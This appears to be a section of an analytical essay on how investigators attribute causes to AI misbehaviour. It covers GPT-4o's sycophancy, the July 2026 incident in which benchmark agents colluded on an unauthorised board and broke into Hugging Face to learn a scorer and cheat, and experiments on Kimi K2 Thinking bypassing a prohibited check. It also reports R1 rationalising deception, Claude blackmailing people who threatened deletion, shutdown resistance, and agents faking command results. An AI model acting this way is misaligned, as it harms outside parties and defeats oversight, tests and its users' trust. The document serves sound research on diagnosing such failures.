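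OpenAI looked for the cause of the model's flattery in its training, since calling the model sycophantic would not explain why it flattered people. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found that account thin but welcomed the longer one that followed on 2 May, which reminded him of a good report on a service outage.

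In the longer account, OpenAI explains that it first trains a model on ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the answers the model produces. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memories of earlier chats, and brought in newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. If so, each change could be an INUS condition, a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result.

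The parts of this account rest on different kinds of support.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The updated model was more sycophantic | Observation after release |
| Each change was beneficial by itself | Tests before release, which did not track sycophancy |
| The changes together produced the sycophancy | Inference, which OpenAI called an early assessment |
| The new reward weakened another that had kept sycophancy in check | Inference |
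| Memory made the sycophancy worse | Observation in some cases, with no evidence of a general effect |

In the second row, a change that raised sycophancy by itself could have passed those tests. The claim that the changes were harmless alone is therefore no better established than the claim that they were harmful together.

Withdrawing the update could not settle the matter either, because it reversed all the changes at once. Suppose that people notice sycophancy once it reaches 5 on some scale, and that each of three changes adds 2. Only all three together reach 5, so removing any one of them would have prevented the problem. If the changes instead add 5, 1 and 1, the first was enough and the other two were redundant. The released model scores 6 in one case and 7 in the other, so it would look much the same in both. To tell the cases apart, OpenAI would need to test models with different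 combinations of the changes. There are eight possible combinations, and the old and released models cover two of them, which leaves six to train.

In a similar test on a smaller scale, *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces unwanted behaviour to the training data behind it. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution*, which covers the same method, describes a harmful behaviour that arose by itself when developers trained the OLMo 2 models on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. The researchers ranked the pairs by suspected influence, then repeated this stage of training from the same starting point, either without the 30,000 most suspect pairs or with the preferences in those pairs reversed. They compared the rates of harmful replies to 120 new prompts with the rate for a model retrained on the original data. This experiment changed the suspected cause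 directly, and OpenAI's published account of GPT-4o does not describe one that did.

To show that the update caused the harm from one particular reply, an investigator would have to replay the conversation with the versions of the model from before and after the update. Even a complete account of the training would not show this.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but many began exchanging messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. Wijk and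 Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to steal so that they could pass the benchmark. But in August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

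Part of their case is that the agents could already get the answers. Each task requires an agent to obtain a secret string by exploiting one specified weakness in a program, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to calculate the secret strings. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained by the wrong method. A calculated string was therefore of little use unless they could make it look legitimate, and details of the scorer would help them do that.

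As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, this assumption was false because OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. The agents could therefore have earned full marks by submitting the strings. If they had realised this, most of them would have had no reason to study the scorer. Their mistaken belief may therefore have been one cause of the attack, alongside any lasting property of the models.

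The rest of the evidence comes from what the agents themselves wrote. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Nobody could read all this in the time available, so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis. These analysis agents labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several labels.

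| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration without a definite aim | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so these counts don't show whether the scorer or the answers were the main motive. That requires a further judgement about each agent, and the analysis classified the main reason as the scorer for about 60 agents and as solutions or records for about 30. If one in four of those 60 actually belonged in the second group, the two motives would tie at about 45 each. Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect the classifications in detail, and they say the distinction between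 the two motives is often ambiguous, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts for what they revealed about the scorer.

The evidence for the scorer explanation varies by agent. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its target program, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. We would expect this if the attack was a means of cheating the benchmark. But another agent, which helped lead the break-in, reasoned that logs of earlier attempts at its own task might contain new ideas even if the attempts had failed. That reasoning fits a search for solutions at least as well as it fits the scorer explanation. Wijk and colleagues' conclusion is plausible for most of the agents, mainly because so many of them had no use for an answer key.

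The investigators also had to ask why the limits on the task did not stop the agents. Ambiguous instructions are a weaker explanation here than in the shutdown tests, because the prompt restricted each agent to one specified weakness and many agents acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An investigator of the lost archive would treat such a line as evidence for P, and close to a smoking gun. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that decided the attack was a legitimate part of its task, but they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

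Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly joined the attack. A tendency in the models may explain this, but the agents also all had impossible tasks, large budgets and hundreds of others urging them on. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted one another's assignments. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing that the internal model was more prone to attack would also require knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched.

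One rival explanation is that later agents were following messages other agents had left in June. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that held those messages and, by its own account, erased them all. New runs began the next day, and by the evening of 8 July agents had set up new ways to communicate, so they did not need the old messages to start again. But the replacement left both the models' training and the main features of their situation in place, so it does not separate the effects of the two.

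OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mainly blames the internal model, which was operating under reduced safeguards, and calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the behaviour to more than two months before the break-in and judged it a failure of alignment as much as of security. The earlier behaviour gives evidence of a tendency that does not depend on the break-in the tendency is meant to explain. However, OpenAI says it found agents using unauthorised message boards in training from May onwards, and an agent might do that without ever attacking an outside company.

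OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the guardrails on OpenAI's released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI can check this by running the guardrails on the saved transcripts. Concluding that the attack depended on the guardrails' absence would also require knowing that an alert would have stopped the agents in time.

Nobody could test the main attribution by replaying the attack, because Wijk and colleagues had no access to the internal model and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. METR wants a full investigation of such incidents to cover the training question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for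 such an investigation, including whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the root causes.

At least 96 transcripts contained command results that agents had faked, though the investigators found only small, obvious experiments among the fakes. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing, which could make that agent's reasons look better than they were. Some of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

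### A procedure for diagnosing a model

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, proposes a procedure for testing whether a model's worrying action came from bad intent. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses. They then change the prompt or the environment and check whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. Since nobody knows the true cause, the paper uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. The researchers tried the procedure in six test environments.

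The related essay on warning shots distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knows that an action violates the user's intent and takes it anyway, from a mistake, in which it does harm without realising it. The essay also outlines one of the paper's cases, in which Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a code library and then save a small file to the project. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model could either fix every error or bypass the check. The prompt prohibited bypassing it, but the model did so in 13% of runs.

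Remarks in the model's reasoning, such as that the repairs would be a lot of work, suggested a tendency to avoid effort. If that was the cause, the model should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors. The main rival explanation was that the model mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them alone when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

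The researchers then looked for signs that the model knew the user would disapprove. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would search its work, expecting that a model that knew would prefer a narrow search after taking a shortcut. They saw no such preference. They treated this as only weak evidence that the model didn't know, because it might have recognised the test, found it confusing or been unwilling to cover up its work. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment.

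The falling shortcut rate is good evidence that the amount of work mattered, but the rate could also fall if the model took shortcuts because it expected to fail at long repairs. The researchers could separate these explanations by giving the model many errors that a single simple command would fix. The third-person test is also limited, because a model's answer about someone else may differ from the judgement that guided its own actions. In another environment, Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when questioned as the agent that had done it, and never when questioned about someone else who had, according to figures quoted in the discussion of *Why did my model do that?* (2026).

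The same discussion includes a result for DeepSeek's R1, which sometimes justified deception by reasoning that it shared another system's ethical stance because they were the same model. Removing such sentences from its reasoning lowered the rate of deception from 46.9% to 33%. By the earlier formula, the excess fraction is 13.9/46.9, or 0.30, so the sentences made a difference, but most of the deception would have occurred without them.

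The essay also lists ten worrying behaviours that investigators later found harmless explanations for, including behaviour in the shutdown tests. In another test, Claude Opus 4.1 responded to people who threatened to delete it by blackmailing them in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. That instruction was clearly an important trigger, but it does not explain the remaining 18% or why this model responded to it with blackmail. The ten cases are also weak evidence of how often worrying behaviour is harmless, because they were selected to illustrate that it can be.

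The essay warns that changing a prompt can go wrong in the same ways as changing a network. The change may remove a factor only partly, it may have side effects, or another factor may compensate. The essay advises investigators to infer little from a failed prediction unless they have shown that the test can detect the motive when it is there. One way to show this would be to build two models that take the same bad action, one on purpose and one by mistake, and see whether investigators can tell which is which.

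Anthropic researchers took a similar approach in 2026 with CHIVE, a system in which an AI agent tests explanations of a model's behaviour by editing prompts. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the behaviour will change after an edit, because the true cause is usually unknown. Each measurement uses 30 responses. When the true rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so a measurement can miss a modest effect.

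According to *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, investigators should rule out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion when designing a test. Palisade's first prompts could be read as giving conflicting instructions. The warning-shot essay adds that a good test gives the model a legitimate way to act, which many ExploitGym tasks unintentionally failed to do. A tendency that appears only when the model has no legitimate option may still be real and dangerous, but it is narrower than a general willingness to break limits.

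### Evidence for the property and for the case

The table compares the investigations by the kinds of evidence they used.

| Investigation | Pattern across cases | Separate test of the tendency | Runs with something changed | Traced steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown tests | Resistance in several of thirteen models | None that isolates self-preservation | Clearer instructions | Gemini's written reasoning |
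| GPT-4o update | More sycophantic replies after the update | Tests of individual changes, but not for sycophancy | Return to an earlier version, reversing every change | None from a particular change to a reply |
| Hugging Face | Over 90% of active agents joined | Earlier use of unauthorised boards, a related behaviour | None of the attack | Messages and written reasoning |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Shortcuts in 13% of runs | Questions in the third person and a choice of review | Fewer errors to fix | Remarks about effort |

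Self-preservation has the weakest independent support, because the only evidence for it in the shutdown studies is the resistance it is meant to explain. Wijk and colleagues call OpenAI's internal model "highly persistent". Persistence could help explain the attack only if that description is based on other tasks rather than the attack itself.

The laziness explanation for Kimi K2 Thinking is better supported, because the researchers used it to correctly predict how the shortcut rate would change before they measured it. But the measurements came from the same task that had suggested the explanation. Evidence that the model also cuts corners in other tasks, such as translation or bookkeeping, would justify treating laziness as a general property.

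The shutdown and Kimi experiments compare rates over many runs, so they do not establish what caused the outcome of any single run. To study one harmful run, an investigator needs at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. The warning-shot essay notes that even these may not be enough if the model was using live outside services, and suggests having a language model simulate the services' replies. The result of such a replay depends partly on the simulation, so it is even more important to replay the unaltered model first.
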